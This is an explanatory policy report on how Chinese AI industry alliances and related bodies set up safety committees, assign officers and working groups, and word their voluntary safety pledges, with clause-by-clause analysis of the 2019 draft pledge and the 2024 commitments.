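# How Chinese AI Industry Alliances Regulate Their Members: Safety Committees, Working Groups and Pledges

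## Who governs AI in China and what an industry alliance is

Chinese AI companies answer to state regulators, and many also belong to industry bodies with rules of their own. These bodies run safety committees, draft voluntary pledges, collect reports from the companies that sign, and test members' models. The most important is the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which started in 2017 with the backing of several ministries and had 1,439 member organisations in February 2026. The AIIA is not a regulator and cannot license a product, fine a company or take a service offline. But it is not purely private, because a research academy under the industry ministry runs its secretariat.

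### The regulator, the ministry and the standards writers

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content and of generative AI services, meaning the chatbots and the image and video generators that the public uses. Its director since 2018, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that this dual role ties AI regulation directly to the party's control of information. The CAC can act against products already on the market. In the first stage of a 2026 campaign against abuses in AI applications, it dealt with more than 14,000 rule-breaking products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest of AI regulation from the law firm 植德律师事务所.

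Before launch, the CAC's main instrument is filing (*bei'an*), which Asia Society describes as the primary clearance mechanism for generative AI services in China. It applies to services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people. The provider submits the service through the CAC's local office, and developers of large foundation models must also undergo a security assessment. An application that only calls an already filed model, for instance through a programming interface, goes through a lighter process of registering with the local office. Once live, the application must show users the name of the model and the filing or launch number.

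The CAC publishes the running totals in notices under its Chinese short name, 国家网信办. The most recent notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (国家网信办, 2026), gives 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications by 31 October 2026. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) gives 64 filed services in December 2023 and 302 a year later.

An older procedure is also called filing. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a guide for companies, explains that services that can sway opinion must file their algorithms under the rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, and on synthetic media, in force since January 2023. The rules on synthetic media cover text generation, so a chatbot can fall under both the older and the newer procedure. A company that announces it has completed its filing could mean either one.

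The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) also regulates the technology industry, but much of its work is to help that industry grow through industrial policy and technical standards. Its officials addressed the AIIA twice in early 2026. Both times they named manufacturing as the main arena for AI and put safety governance near the end of their list of priorities, according to two summaries by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work (*China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* and *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization*).

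The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is MIIT's research academy. Its white papers set out the ministry's views on a technology, its engineers run technical trials, and its experts contribute to legislation such as the Cybersecurity Law. New America's *Profile* (2018) credited CAICT with significant regulatory roles, including helping to oversee industry alliances. CAICT has also tested AI systems as a third party since 2018, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions that do work similar to that of the British and American AI safety institutes.

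TC260, a technical committee inside China's national standards body, develops standards for cybersecurity and AI safety. In September 2024 it issued an AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses risks from bias to the loss of human control over advanced systems. A year later it published a second version, written with the national computer emergency response team under the CAC's guidance. MIIT has a separate AI standards committee, MIIT/TC1. By April 2026, MIIT/TC1 had more than 1,000 member organisations and had issued 23 standards for the ministry's industrial sectors.

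### Four kinds of body with similar names

Companies and institutes join a great many bodies around these state organs, and the names are a poor guide to what each one is.

An industry alliance (*chanye lianmeng*) brings together companies, universities, research institutes and often local governments in one industry. *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (Luong and Arnold, 2021) describes a model in which a government sponsor typically sets up the alliance, funds it and supervises its decisions. China had 190 alliances in the AI sector by 2019. Joining can have financial benefits. In Hangzhou, for example, a company had to take part in the city's technology alliance to qualify for certain research subsidies. An alliance's pledges apply only to those who sign them, and signing is not legally binding. The AIIA's 2019 draft pledge has 18 articles, none of which sets a penalty.

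A registered association is a legal person with a charter, officers and a registration with the civil affairs authorities. Companies and institutes usually set it up together, and a government department supervises it. The Internet Society of China, founded in 2001, works under MIIT, and the Cyber Security Association of China, founded in 2016, works under the CAC. Their members include internet and security companies, universities and research institutes. An association can hold members to its charter and expel them, but its codes of conduct are voluntary promises, much like an alliance's.

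Legal form is a poor guide to an organisation's distance from the state. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that another MIIT institute, the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), is the lead coordinator for more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Associations also have their own AI committees, and one of these, the China Computer Industry Association's AIIC, is easily confused with the AIIA. According to a press item, 中华网's *云天励飞当选AI推理芯片工作组组长单位，携手产业链推进国产推理生态建设* (2026), the AIIC put a chip company in charge of its working group on inference chips in August 2026. That group has nothing to do with safety pledges.

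TC260 is a state standards committee whose working groups include experts from institutes and companies. Its documents are official, but that does not make them binding. The AI Safety Governance Framework is voluntary, whereas a technical standard can become hard to avoid once a regulator uses it to judge a filing.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of institutes despite its English name, and its Chinese name ends in *yanjiu wangluo*, "research network". A group of well-connected policy figures founded it in February 2025 on the margins of the Paris AI summit, including Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Its members are universities, state-backed laboratories and MIIT institutes, not companies. Its website presents it as China's representative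 in dialogue with AI safety institutes abroad, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* noted at the time. Singer and colleagues judged its leaders' claim to government support credible but could not establish the exact relationship. They also found no sign that it sets binding requirements for developers or tests models itself. In mid-2026 Asia Society reported that the network still did no testing, although several of its members did.

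CAICT is involved in almost every part of this system. It manages the AIIA, its experts sit on TC260 working groups, and it belongs to CnAISDA. Some individuals also hold posts in more than one body. Wei Kai presented the AIIA's annual report in February 2026 as head of its general group, and two months later he addressed the alliance again as secretary general of MIIT/TC1. When the same idea appears in a pledge, a standard and a test, these are not necessarily three independent endorsements, because the same few offices may have written all three.

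### The launch and growth of the AIIA

The AIIA launched on 13 October 2017, three months after the State Council, China's cabinet, published its national plan for AI. Cheng's launch-day report, *China calls for AI alliance* (2017), says that ministries and commissions backed the alliance and that institutes such as CAICT were to lead it. This is compatible with two accounts that differ on who founded it. Luong and Arnold name a group of institutions led by four government bodies (the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency; the Ministry of Science and Technology; MIIT; and the CAC). New America's *Translation* (2019), which follows the alliance's own website, puts CAICT at the head of the founding group and describes the alliance as "pseudo-official". At the ceremony, an NDRC deputy director spoke about the need to unite companies and institutes along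 the whole industry chain. The alliance's original purpose was industrial, and it took up safety work later.

More than 240 companies and institutes took part at the start. By March 2020 the alliance reported 630 members, but its membership list had 567 names, a tenth fewer, so its other figures about itself should be read with some caution. The AIIA's annual report of February 2026 gives the current count as 1,439 members and 45 working groups. For 2025 it lists 337 new members, 223 events, 13 research reports and 58 technical specifications. The alliance has since added more groups, including three in April 2026 for AI-native technologies, intelligent transport and intelligent terminals.

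The alliance describes itself as "driven by the market and dominated by companies." Luong and Arnold checked this against the 2020 membership list. Companies made up 511 of the 567 members, but state-owned enterprises and government entities held nearly half of the vice-chair seats, the top tier, compared with 19 percent of the middle tier and 9 percent of ordinary memberships. Luong and Arnold infer that the alliance follows the central government's priorities where those diverge from the industry's. The inference is reasonable, but a seat count cannot show who prevails in a disagreement, and Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei were also vice-chairs.

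Their stronger evidence concerns money. The winner of the AIIA's 2018 medical AI competition, a start-up called iDeepWise, received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million in research subsidies over three years and 20 million in investment from a state-backed fund. Good standing in such an alliance can matter a great deal to a small company.

Safety is one of many areas the AIIA works on. Three of the six research products it released in February 2026 dealt with safety, security or algorithm governance. The other three covered hardware performance, AI agents in insurance and practical advice on applying AI.

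### Self-discipline under official guidance

Chinese industry alliances promote *zilü*, usually translated as "self-discipline". It means a company's duty to govern its own conduct, within the law and in the direction that officials indicate. In English-language policy debates, by contrast, "self-regulation" tends to mean that companies set their own rules so that the state doesn't have to.

The AIIA's 2019 draft pledge combines industry self-regulation and compliance with state rules. Article 10 calls for ethics reviews by companies, norms of behaviour and, over time, supervision by the industry itself. Article 15 commits every signatory to obey laws, regulations and "relevant state provisions", and Article 16 commits them to accept supervision by society. The text does not present the pledge as a substitute for regulation.

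Officials use the idea of self-regulation in the same way. At the AIIA's February 2026 meeting, an MIIT deputy director-general, Gan Xiaobin, listed stronger industry self-regulation among the ministry's priorities, and CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, put self-discipline on the alliance's agenda for the year. (SESEC's English summary uses "self-regulation" for Gan and "self-discipline" for Yu, presumably for the same Chinese word.) The alliance takes its programme from a ministry, which a lobby trying to keep the government out would not do. This also makes the pledges harder to interpret, because a company may sign out of fear of the risk, to please MIIT, or because the text repeats what the CAC already demands.

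### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so *rengong zhineng anquan* covers both AI safety and AI security. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, distinguishes AI safety, which is about preventing broadly harmful consequences of AI systems, such as accidents and misuse, from AI security, which is about protecting the systems themselves from attack and compromise. Concordia AI writes "safety/security" where the context does not show which is meant. New America's translation of the 2019 pledge uses "secure/safe", and an AIIA committee appears in English as the "Security&Safety Governance Committee" in AI Standards Hub's profile of Naying Hu, a committee officer from CAICT.

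In Chinese practice, *anquan* also covers the control of content. Singer and colleagues note that the *anquan* tests run by CAICT and other CnAISDA members range from checking for outputs that the government considers harmful to the national image to checking whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. In early 2024, Concordia AI found that the safety projects and committees of influential industry associations dealt mainly with content and data security, and much less with severe risks from the most capable models (frontier risks). Readers therefore can't tell which dangers an alliance is addressing just from the fact that it has set up an *anquan* committee or run an *anquan* test.

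### What an alliance might add

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can refuse a filing and remove a product, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) can write industrial policy and issue standards. According to Asia Society, neither has the specialised capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, and the technical institutes that can test them have no authority over the companies. The study calls this the expertise-authority gap and finds a version of it in Washington too.

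An alliance with CAICT as its secretariat operates in that gap. It can ask members for things that no rule yet demands, bring rival companies together, and explain to them what the state is about to require. For example, when the AIIA founded its entertainment committee on 3 September 2026, the head of CAICT's internet law centre explained draft rules on digital humans to video platforms, talent agencies, AI companies and law firms, according to 财经网's *AIIA智慧文娱委员会成立会在京成功召开* (2026). The briefing may be useful to the companies that attended, but it is not evidence that any model became safer.

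This report asks what industry alliances do that the ministries do not, and how far an outsider can tell whether it works. Founding ceremonies and announcements are plentiful, but there is less evidence that an outsider can check, such as a list of signatories, a company's published account of what it has done, a test result that names the model, or a sentence from a pledge that later appears in a binding standard.

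## How a safety committee is set up: hosts, members and working groups

Three Chinese industry bodies set up groups on AI safety and security within five weeks in autumn 2023. The Greater China branch of the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an international industry organisation, launched an AI security working group on 7 September. The AIIA announced its safety governance committee on 27 September, and the Cyber Security Association of China (CSAC) inaugurated an AI security governance committee on 12 October. The World Internet Conference (WIC), an international organisation based in Beijing that holds a yearly summit in Wuzhen, set up an AI committee in November 2024.

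New regulation probably explains some of the rush, since companies had good reason to want access to the officials who would interpret it. China issued interim measures on generative AI in July 2023. On 11 October, TC260 released a draft standard for the security reviews that providers need when they register a service, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*.

Safety committees are usually set up in the same order. A host body decides to create one, and its secretariat drafts a founding document. Founding members join, someone becomes chair, working groups divide up the subjects, and the committee adopts a plan for the year. Outsiders can follow some of these steps closely but see very little of others.

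### The decision and the founding document

The AIIA said that CAICT had entrusted it with creating the safety governance committee (*anquan zhili weiyuanhui*). CAICT runs the alliance's secretariat, so in effect it gave the job to an office it already managed. Concordia AI's summary of the announcement doesn't mention a request from members, though they may have wanted the committee too.

The committee received four tasks: to bring the industry's views into policymaking, to support the development of AI safety and security platforms, to promote learning from the safety supervision industry, and to lead discussion of governance. None involves inspecting members or handling complaints. On paper, the committee began as a channel between companies and officials, with some technical work.

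Accounts differ on who initiated the CSAC committee. Gao, in *China Cyberspace Security Association establishes a special AI regulation committee* (the title uses another translation of CSAC's Chinese name), credits Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and other AI companies, and mentions the national computer emergency response team (CNCERT) only among the other founding members. Global Times' *China’s cyber security association sets up special committee to bolster AI research* (2023) lists CNCERT first among five initiators, followed by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei.

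The Global Times account of who was in charge is more plausible. CNCERT, like the association, works under the CAC. Zhao Zeliang, a CAC deputy director, told the inaugural meeting that the association would build the committee into the authoritative organisation on AI security governance.

The CSA group has the weakest official ties of the four, and the WIC committee has the strongest. TechNode names Ant Group, Huawei, Baidu and ByteDance as founding members of the CSA group, and also lists the state-backed operator China Telecom, the National FinTech Evaluation Center and Xidian University as initiators. TechNode's report mentions no ministry. The WIC conference is organised by the CAC, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The Star's *China creates AI advisory body, with Alibaba Cloud founder as chief expert* (2024) reported that the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, said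 at the launch that the new committee would foster international cooperation.

A good founding document specifies what a committee covers, who can sit on it, who runs its office and who funds it. MIIT published such a plan for its AI standards committee. The plan places the secretariat at CAICT and makes CAICT responsible for the secretariat's working conditions and matching funds.

In the English-language literature, the closest thing to a charter for the AIIA's safety committee is the list of four tasks. Neither Concordia AI's reports nor *Chinese AISI Counterparts* gives a charter, admission rules, a budget or a procedure for removing a member. The alliance posts its notices on the Chinese messaging service WeChat, so a fuller text may exist there. That text would be the first place to check whether the committee could discipline a company.

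### Open calls and invitations

The CSAC committee started with 58 member organisations, made up of universities, research institutes and companies. Neither Gao nor Global Times explains how the association chose them. The number gives some idea of the committee's reach but little idea of how active its members are, since an organisation that sends a junior employee to one meeting still counts as a member.

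The AIIA has used open calls, at least for projects. In October 2023, it invited organisations to become the first partners in a project on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. In March 2026, TC260 also put out a public call for members of its new AI security working group, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership* (2026).

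The CSA branch's published rules require candidates for individual expert membership to have ten years in digital technology and an important role in research, standards or technical management. Their employer must already belong to the alliance. A member organisation can nominate candidates, or they can apply directly, and the branch then reviews the application. These conditions apply to the branch's experts in general, and the AI group's page doesn't list separate ones.

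The WIC committee combines both kinds of membership, since its members are individual specialists but many represent a company or an institute. It began with more than 170 members (China Daily, 2024) and had over 190 a year later. The first members included the British computer scientist Wendy Hall, Schahram Dustdar of the Vienna University of Technology, and delegates from the American chipmaker AMD.

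Each of the committee's programmes also has a roster that separates WIC member organisations, invited experts and observers. The World Internet Conference (2025) published the standards roster in July 2025, listing 28 organisations, five experts and four observers. Its roster for the AI safety and governance programme lists 24 organisations, 12 experts and one observer, the model developer MiniMax.

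Fifteen organisations, including Alibaba, Ant Group and Tencent, are in both the safety programme and the standards programme. Baidu, Huawei and iFLYTEK, which all develop large models, are in the standards programme but not the safety one. DeepSeek and Zhipu AI are in neither. The safety programme also includes state television's internet company, the maker of a note-taking app and Sri Lanka's computer emergency response team. The conference seems to have filled the places from its existing membership, which differs from the set of companies whose models pose the most serious risks.

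An open call for members makes it harder to accuse the host of favouritism and gives small companies a way in, but it can produce a group so large that nobody will discuss an embarrassing failure. Invitations let the host pick the companies that matter most, but also leave out awkward ones. Outsiders need at least a published list of members to tell which the host has done. The WIC programmes provide one, while the surveys of the AIIA's safety committee don't even give the total number of members.

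### State chairs and company chairs

The officers of the CSAC committee all came from state or state-backed institutions. Gao reports that Lu Wei, a deputy director of CNCERT, became the first chair. Huang Tiejun, the president of BAAI, and Qiao Yu, an assistant director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, became vice-chairs. The association's deputy secretary-general, Wang Jianbing, became the committee's secretary-general. Alibaba Cloud and Huawei helped launch the committee, but neither got one of these posts.

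Both leaders of the CSA group, by contrast, work for companies. The branch's page on the group lists them as Huang Lei, a data security specialist at China Telecom's research institute, and Wang Weiqiang, who heads machine intelligence at Ant Group.

Wang Jian, who chairs the WIC committee, is harder to classify because he founded Alibaba Cloud but is also an academician of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and the director of Zhejiang Lab, a research laboratory. In November 2025 the committee gave its companies more senior positions. The new vice-chairs included representatives of the security company 360, Ant Group, the technology news outlet TMTpost and Keeson Technology, according to China Daily (2025).

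Hosts have reasons to prefer an official as chair. Someone from CNCERT can convene competitors without seeming to favour any of them, and can tell them what the CAC is thinking. But a company may hesitate to describe a dangerous flaw in its model to someone whose parent agency can take the model offline. Company chairs know the technology and may hear more from their peers, but rivals may suspect them of steering the work to suit their own companies. Choosing a chair from a research institute doesn't fully remove that suspicion, because BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory develop large models of their own.

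The English-language surveys do not name the AIIA committee's chair or vice-chairs. They do identify one outside participant, Concordia AI, which disclosed in *The State of AI Safety in China* that it held the position of deputy chief expert on the committee. Concordia AI has also written more about the committee in English than any other organisation, so its role is a reason for some caution, although the same publication criticised the committee's safety benchmark for concentrating on content and data security. The sources otherwise name only Naying Hu of CAICT.

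### How the AIIA divides the work

Several groups within the AIIA handle safety questions. Its policy and law working group dates from the alliance's founding, while the safety governance committee and a working group on science and technology ethics were set up in late 2023. CAICT helps organise all three. Their meetings usually include companies, universities and government-linked think tanks.

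The policy and law group has begun to consider more severe risks. In January 2024 it held a forum on the legal regulation of artificial general intelligence, along with a meeting to renew its leadership (so the leaders of at least some of the alliance's groups serve fixed terms). In *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI took the forum as a sign of new interest in frontier safety. The group also discussed a draft AI law by Chinese legal scholars, which would require safety assessments of "critical AI", and it seems to have contributed to that draft. No other AIIA group in these surveys has been as closely involved with legislation.

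The alliance announced the ethics group in December 2023. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* found that almost all of the group's panel of guiding experts were scholars from the "Seven Sons of National Defence", universities with especially close ties to the Chinese military. The finding matters mostly to foreign institutions that are considering cooperation. It also suggests that the alliance did not choose the panel to represent the companies whose ethics reviews it might influence.

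The safety governance committee had produced the most work on frontier risks by spring 2024. It had developed a safety benchmark (a set of test questions for models) with CAICT, and was working on a standard for the safety of coding models and a risk management framework. In March 2024, Concordia AI and CAICT used the committee to ask companies for examples of good practice in managing frontier risks. The topics included red-teaming (testing a model by deliberately trying to make it misbehave), protecting model weights, reporting vulnerabilities and policies that tie further development to risk thresholds. The organisers evidently knew what leading foreign developers were doing, but the call for examples isn't evidence that Chinese companies were doing the same.

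The gap between announcement and result is clearest in alignment. On 8 October 2023 the AIIA announced a joint project with CAICT called "Deep Alignment", whose Chinese name translates as "AI Value Alignment Partnership Plan". The alliance said that aligning AI with human values was increasingly urgent, and it promised an operational guide to value alignment, databases and technical tools for assessing models. A year later, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* could find no outputs. The partners may have worked in private, or the project may have stalled. Either way, the public cannot yet learn anything about a company's models from its claim to have taken part in Deep Alignment.

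The committee's work is hard to separate from CAICT's, because CAICT also publishes on AI safety under its own name. CAICT's 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, traces its approach to CAICT's earlier papers on trustworthy AI, safety and risk. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* treats CAICT and the AIIA together because they often act jointly. It seems safest to credit the committee only with work that carries its name.

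### Annual plans and what came of them

The WIC committee has the clearest yearly cycle. On 6 November 2025 its members met in Wuzhen, where the leaders of its three programmes (standards, safety and governance, and industry) reported on their work and plans. The chairs then approved the 2025 work report and a draft plan for 2026. The committee reported more than ten meetings and three research outcomes for 2025. Its themes for 2026 include identifying and jointly governing frontier safety risks, as well as responsible AI and "AI empowering life", which are broad enough to cover seminars on almost any AI topic.

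A preview in China Daily (2025) named two of the committee's publications, a report on the state of AI standards around the world and another on a global framework for AI safety. About 40 experts from Chinese and foreign institutions contributed to the safety report. Concordia AI notes that it warned of risks to "even human survival", discussed misuse involving weapons of mass destruction, and called for UN-centred arrangements that would include more countries in the safety testing of frontier models. The recommendations are for governments and don't commit the companies on the committee to anything.

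The CSA group's plan consists of four general goals, including a complete research framework and more exchange between members. Its page gives the date of the next meeting as 1 January 1970, which is what software displays when nobody has entered a date. The missing date doesn't prove that the group is inactive, since the page also lists twelve publications, including a classification of threats to language models, a risk management framework and a map of the AI security industry.

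Two of the twelve are testing standards from the World Digital Technology Academy, a separate international body. According to *The State of AI Safety in China*, every lead author on one of them, a method for testing how well language models withstand attacks, was an Ant Group employee. Ant Group's Wang Weiqiang also co-leads the CSA group. So one company did most of the writing on a standard that two organisations can present as their own.

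The CSAC committee's best-documented product is a collection of Chinese text, the first that the state officially promoted. Such a collection mainly helps companies build models. The committee had also carried out safety or security evaluations by May 2024, but Concordia AI could not establish what they covered.

### A network without staff

CnAISDA launched in February 2025 without many of the usual steps. It had eight member institutes and ten listed experts, but no named director. DigiChina lists the members as BAAI, CAICT, the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua University.

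The network's hub is Tsinghua University, where it has its address and telephone number. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance organised the Paris launch with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, according to its *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). When Singer and colleagues studied the network in June 2025, they found no sign of separate staff, research teams or a budget. By comparison, the British institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which the same researchers published in AI Frontiers that October, reported little change in the network.

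The design makes sense as a political compromise. During 2024, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to be competing to become China's AI safety institute, and websites were set up in the name of such an institute. A network let the government raise the standing of several institutions without choosing one over the others. Some were still left out, including Beijing's municipal AI safety institute, although its head, Zeng Yi, is listed among CnAISDA's leaders through his post at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. CCID's inclusion was a surprise. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might provide administrative support, as it does for industry associations, or represent industrial development among members more concerned with safety.

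CnAISDA's place in the government was still uncertain in October 2025. An NDRC official had publicly confirmed that the network had government backing, but no ministry had announced that it was in charge. The network has no member companies, and its main link to the industry is CAICT.

| Body | Host | Overseeing ministry | Members | Chair | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIIA safety governance committee | AIIA, with CAICT as secretariat | MIIT (through CAICT), with the NDRC, the science ministry and the CAC | Number missing from the surveys | Name missing from the surveys | Safety benchmark with CAICT; call for examples of good practice |
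| CSAC AI security governance committee | Cyber Security Association of China | CAC | 58 organisations at launch | Lu Wei, CNCERT | Chinese text corpus; evaluations of unknown content |
| CSA AI security working group | Cloud Security Alliance, Greater China | None named | Seven founding organisations named | Huang Lei, China Telecom; Wang Weiqiang, Ant Group | Twelve publications, including two testing standards |
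| WIC AI committee | World Internet Conference | CAC | Over 190 experts in November 2025 | Wang Jian, Zhejiang Lab | Reports on AI standards and global safety governance |
| CnAISDA | Network of eight institutes, with its hub at Tsinghua | Unclear; an NDRC official confirmed state backing | Eight institutes | No director named at launch | International events and statements |

### Duplicate committees

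The AIIA and CSAC committees have almost the same name in Chinese, and their subjects overlap. The CSAC committee covers the security of language models, content and data, as well as privacy and intellectual property. Content and data security are also the main subjects of the AIIA committee's benchmark. The main difference is that the AIIA is closer to MIIT and the CSAC to the CAC, so a company that wants to be heard by both regulators has a reason to join both committees.

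Institutes under the same ministry also duplicate each other's work. BIIA's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* reports that another MIIT institute, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, recruited companies to build a safety benchmark. The centre argued that existing frameworks could not meet the complex needs of safety governance. That may be true, but CAICT, also under MIIT, already offers companies a benchmark.

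Large companies can take part in all these groups. Huawei helped to found the CSAC and CSA groups and sits in the WIC standards programme. Huawei, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent also had representatives on MIIT's 41-member standards committee when it began in December 2024, according to TechNode's *China’s Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI standardization technical committee* (2024). A start-up with a capable model and a small policy team would struggle to do the same. It will probably choose the committee closest to the regulator it fears most, which may not be the one doing the most useful safety work.

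### Wei Kai and other shared office-holders

Wei Kai's posts show how closely these bodies are connected. He heads the AIIA's general group, serves as secretary general of MIIT's AI standards committee, directs the AI research institute at CAICT and co-leads the WIC's standards programme. CnAISDA's website lists him among its leaders, and *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, a page about dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, also lists him.

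Wei probably owes these posts more to his position at CAICT than to his personal influence. Each body wanted CAICT's involvement, and he runs the part of CAICT that deals with AI. Similarly, his superior, Yu Xiaohui, is both president of CAICT and secretary-general of the AIIA, according to Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site. If Wei changed jobs, his successor would quite likely inherit several of the seats.

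Someone who attends all the meetings can stop two committees from defining the same risk differently, and can raise a concern from a scientific dialogue at a standards meeting within weeks. But that person would also be poorly placed to criticise the results. If the AIIA's safety work had a serious weakness, the people who knew most about it would include those responsible for the alliance, and some of them would also be representing China's approach abroad.

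The overlap extends beyond CAICT. Qiao Yu of the Shanghai AI Laboratory was a founding vice-chair of the CSAC committee and is an invited expert in the WIC safety programme. His laboratory also belongs to CnAISDA. Zeng Yi co-leads the WIC programme and is one of CnAISDA's leaders. The CSAC committee's first chair came from CNCERT, which also co-founded the WIC.

The WIC programmes include people from outside this circle. John Higgins, who chairs the Global Digital Foundation, co-leads the work on standards with Wei. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-leads the work on safety with Zeng, and also co-led the 2025 safety report. The AIIA and CSAC committees are closer to the companies that build China's models, and published accounts of them list no outsider in a comparable position.

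## What the pledges say, clause by clause

Between 2019 and 2026, the pledges moved from ethical principles to duties inside a company, and then to rules for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own by operating tools and other software). They became more practical, but not steadily stricter. For example, the 2019 draft includes a duty to let people take over a system before it gets out of control, but the general texts of 2024 and 2025 do not.

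### The draft joint pledge of 2019

The AIIA published its draft joint pledge on 31 May 2019 and invited comments from members and the public until 30 June. In New America's translation, the first four of the 18 articles are about values that a company could endorse without changing any product: human dignity, well-being, fairness and the avoidance of harm.

Articles 5 to 9 are more technical. Article 5 commits developers to assessing a system's risks throughout its life and ensuring that people can supervise it and promptly take over. Under Article 6, developers should be able to reproduce a system's decisions and to explain, predict and trace its results. Article 8 encourages new kinds of insurance to spread the risks of AI, and Article 9 calls for continual testing so that algorithms do not discriminate by race, gender, nationality, age or religion.

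No company can meet some of these commitments. CAICT concedes in its 2026 report on safety governance that developers can hardly trace how parameters affect an output in models with hundreds of billions of them. A company that signed Article 6 and then launched a large language model would be in breach from the first day, unless the article's opening words about "continuously" improving transparency excuse it. Such a commitment is about as hard to enforce as a vague one, because every signatory breaks it.

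The later articles mostly cover activities such as ethics reviews, open-source sharing, public education and retraining for people whose jobs AI has replaced. Article 11, probably the most useful to an outsider, would have signatories help write standards that make ethical principles measurable and build the capacity to assess them. Article 18 makes the AIIA responsible for revising and interpreting the pledge, so the alliance would decide what the pledge meant if someone accused a member of breaking it. New America could not tell from the draft whether all members would sign a final version.

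### The six promises of December 2024

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (December 2024) has much less philosophy. It has a short preamble, six promises and a list of the first 17 companies to sign. The 2025 revision, which Secrss reproduced in Chinese and English, keeps the substance of the first five promises. Its Chinese wording is sometimes looser than the English and occasionally stricter.

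In the first promise, a company commits to appointing someone responsible for AI safety and security, forming specialised teams to assess risks, and managing those risks from development through deployment. It also commits to setting its own "risk baselines", which define how much risk it will accept, and to taking safety measures when it releases a model as open source.

Two adjectives give companies most of their leeway. The baselines have to be "realistic" (*fuhe shiji xuqiu*, meaning that they should fit actual needs). Nobody has specified whose needs, so a company's need to launch before its competitors could count. The open-source measures have to be "appropriate" (*xiangying*, closer to "corresponding"). This is the more serious gap, because a company cannot take back a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) once it has published them. CAICT's own report notes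 that simple back-end safeguards are hard to apply to open-source AI.

A company could show that it had kept this promise by publishing the name of the person in charge, the baseline itself and who can delay a launch. Having a team proves little because, according to CAICT's report, AI safety in large companies usually belongs to one business department, which struggles to coordinate the engineers, lawyers and IT staff it depends on. The best evidence would be an example of a launch the team had postponed, with the reason, though few companies would volunteer this.

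The second promise, on testing, is firmer about when companies test than about what they test for. Companies promise to have dedicated experts red-team a model before they release or update it. For large models, they promise to give priority to testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, health care, finance and law, all sectors where companies want to sell AI. A company could claim to have met the wording by testing whether its model gave reliable legal advice, without looking at weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. In the English version companies "rigorously" test their models, but the Chinese has no such adverb.

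CAICT's report describes a professional red team as taking the attacker's point of view and trying to extract information, get round ethical rules and push the model across red lines, including through long conversations and combinations of text and images. Good evidence of such a test would identify the exact model version, the date, the kinds of attack and the results. A company's general statement that it does red-teaming doesn't show that it tested the model it has just released.

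The third promise covers training data and the data that a business handles for its customers. Companies promise to watch for data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupt material in a training set, and to deal with it "promptly". They also promise to encrypt operational data, restrict access to trade secrets, private information and files that users upload, and prevent the model from revealing any of it without authorisation. Chinese law already requires much of this data protection in some form, so a company may have done most of the work before it signed. A written encryption policy is easy to produce, so an outsider would learn more if the company reported how many poisoned sources it had found, or let researchers try to extract another customer's files from the model.

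The infrastructure promise is the closest to established cybersecurity practice, so it is probably the easiest to audit. Companies promise to monitor the hardware and software that their AI systems run on, carry out regular penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) and keep an emergency plan that assigns responsibilities. Such tests should find flaws like the one CAICT's report describes in Ollama, a tool for running models on one's own machines. When people used Ollama to deploy DeepSeek's models, it left a network port open by default with no authentication, so a stranger could reach the service from outside.

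The wording doesn't specify how often "regular" is. Companies also promise to "report" weaknesses, without saying to whom. An outsider could reasonably ask when the tests took place, what they covered and how long the company took to fix serious flaws. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) found the duties on data and infrastructure more comprehensive than those in the Seoul Commitments, which AI companies from several countries made in May 2024.

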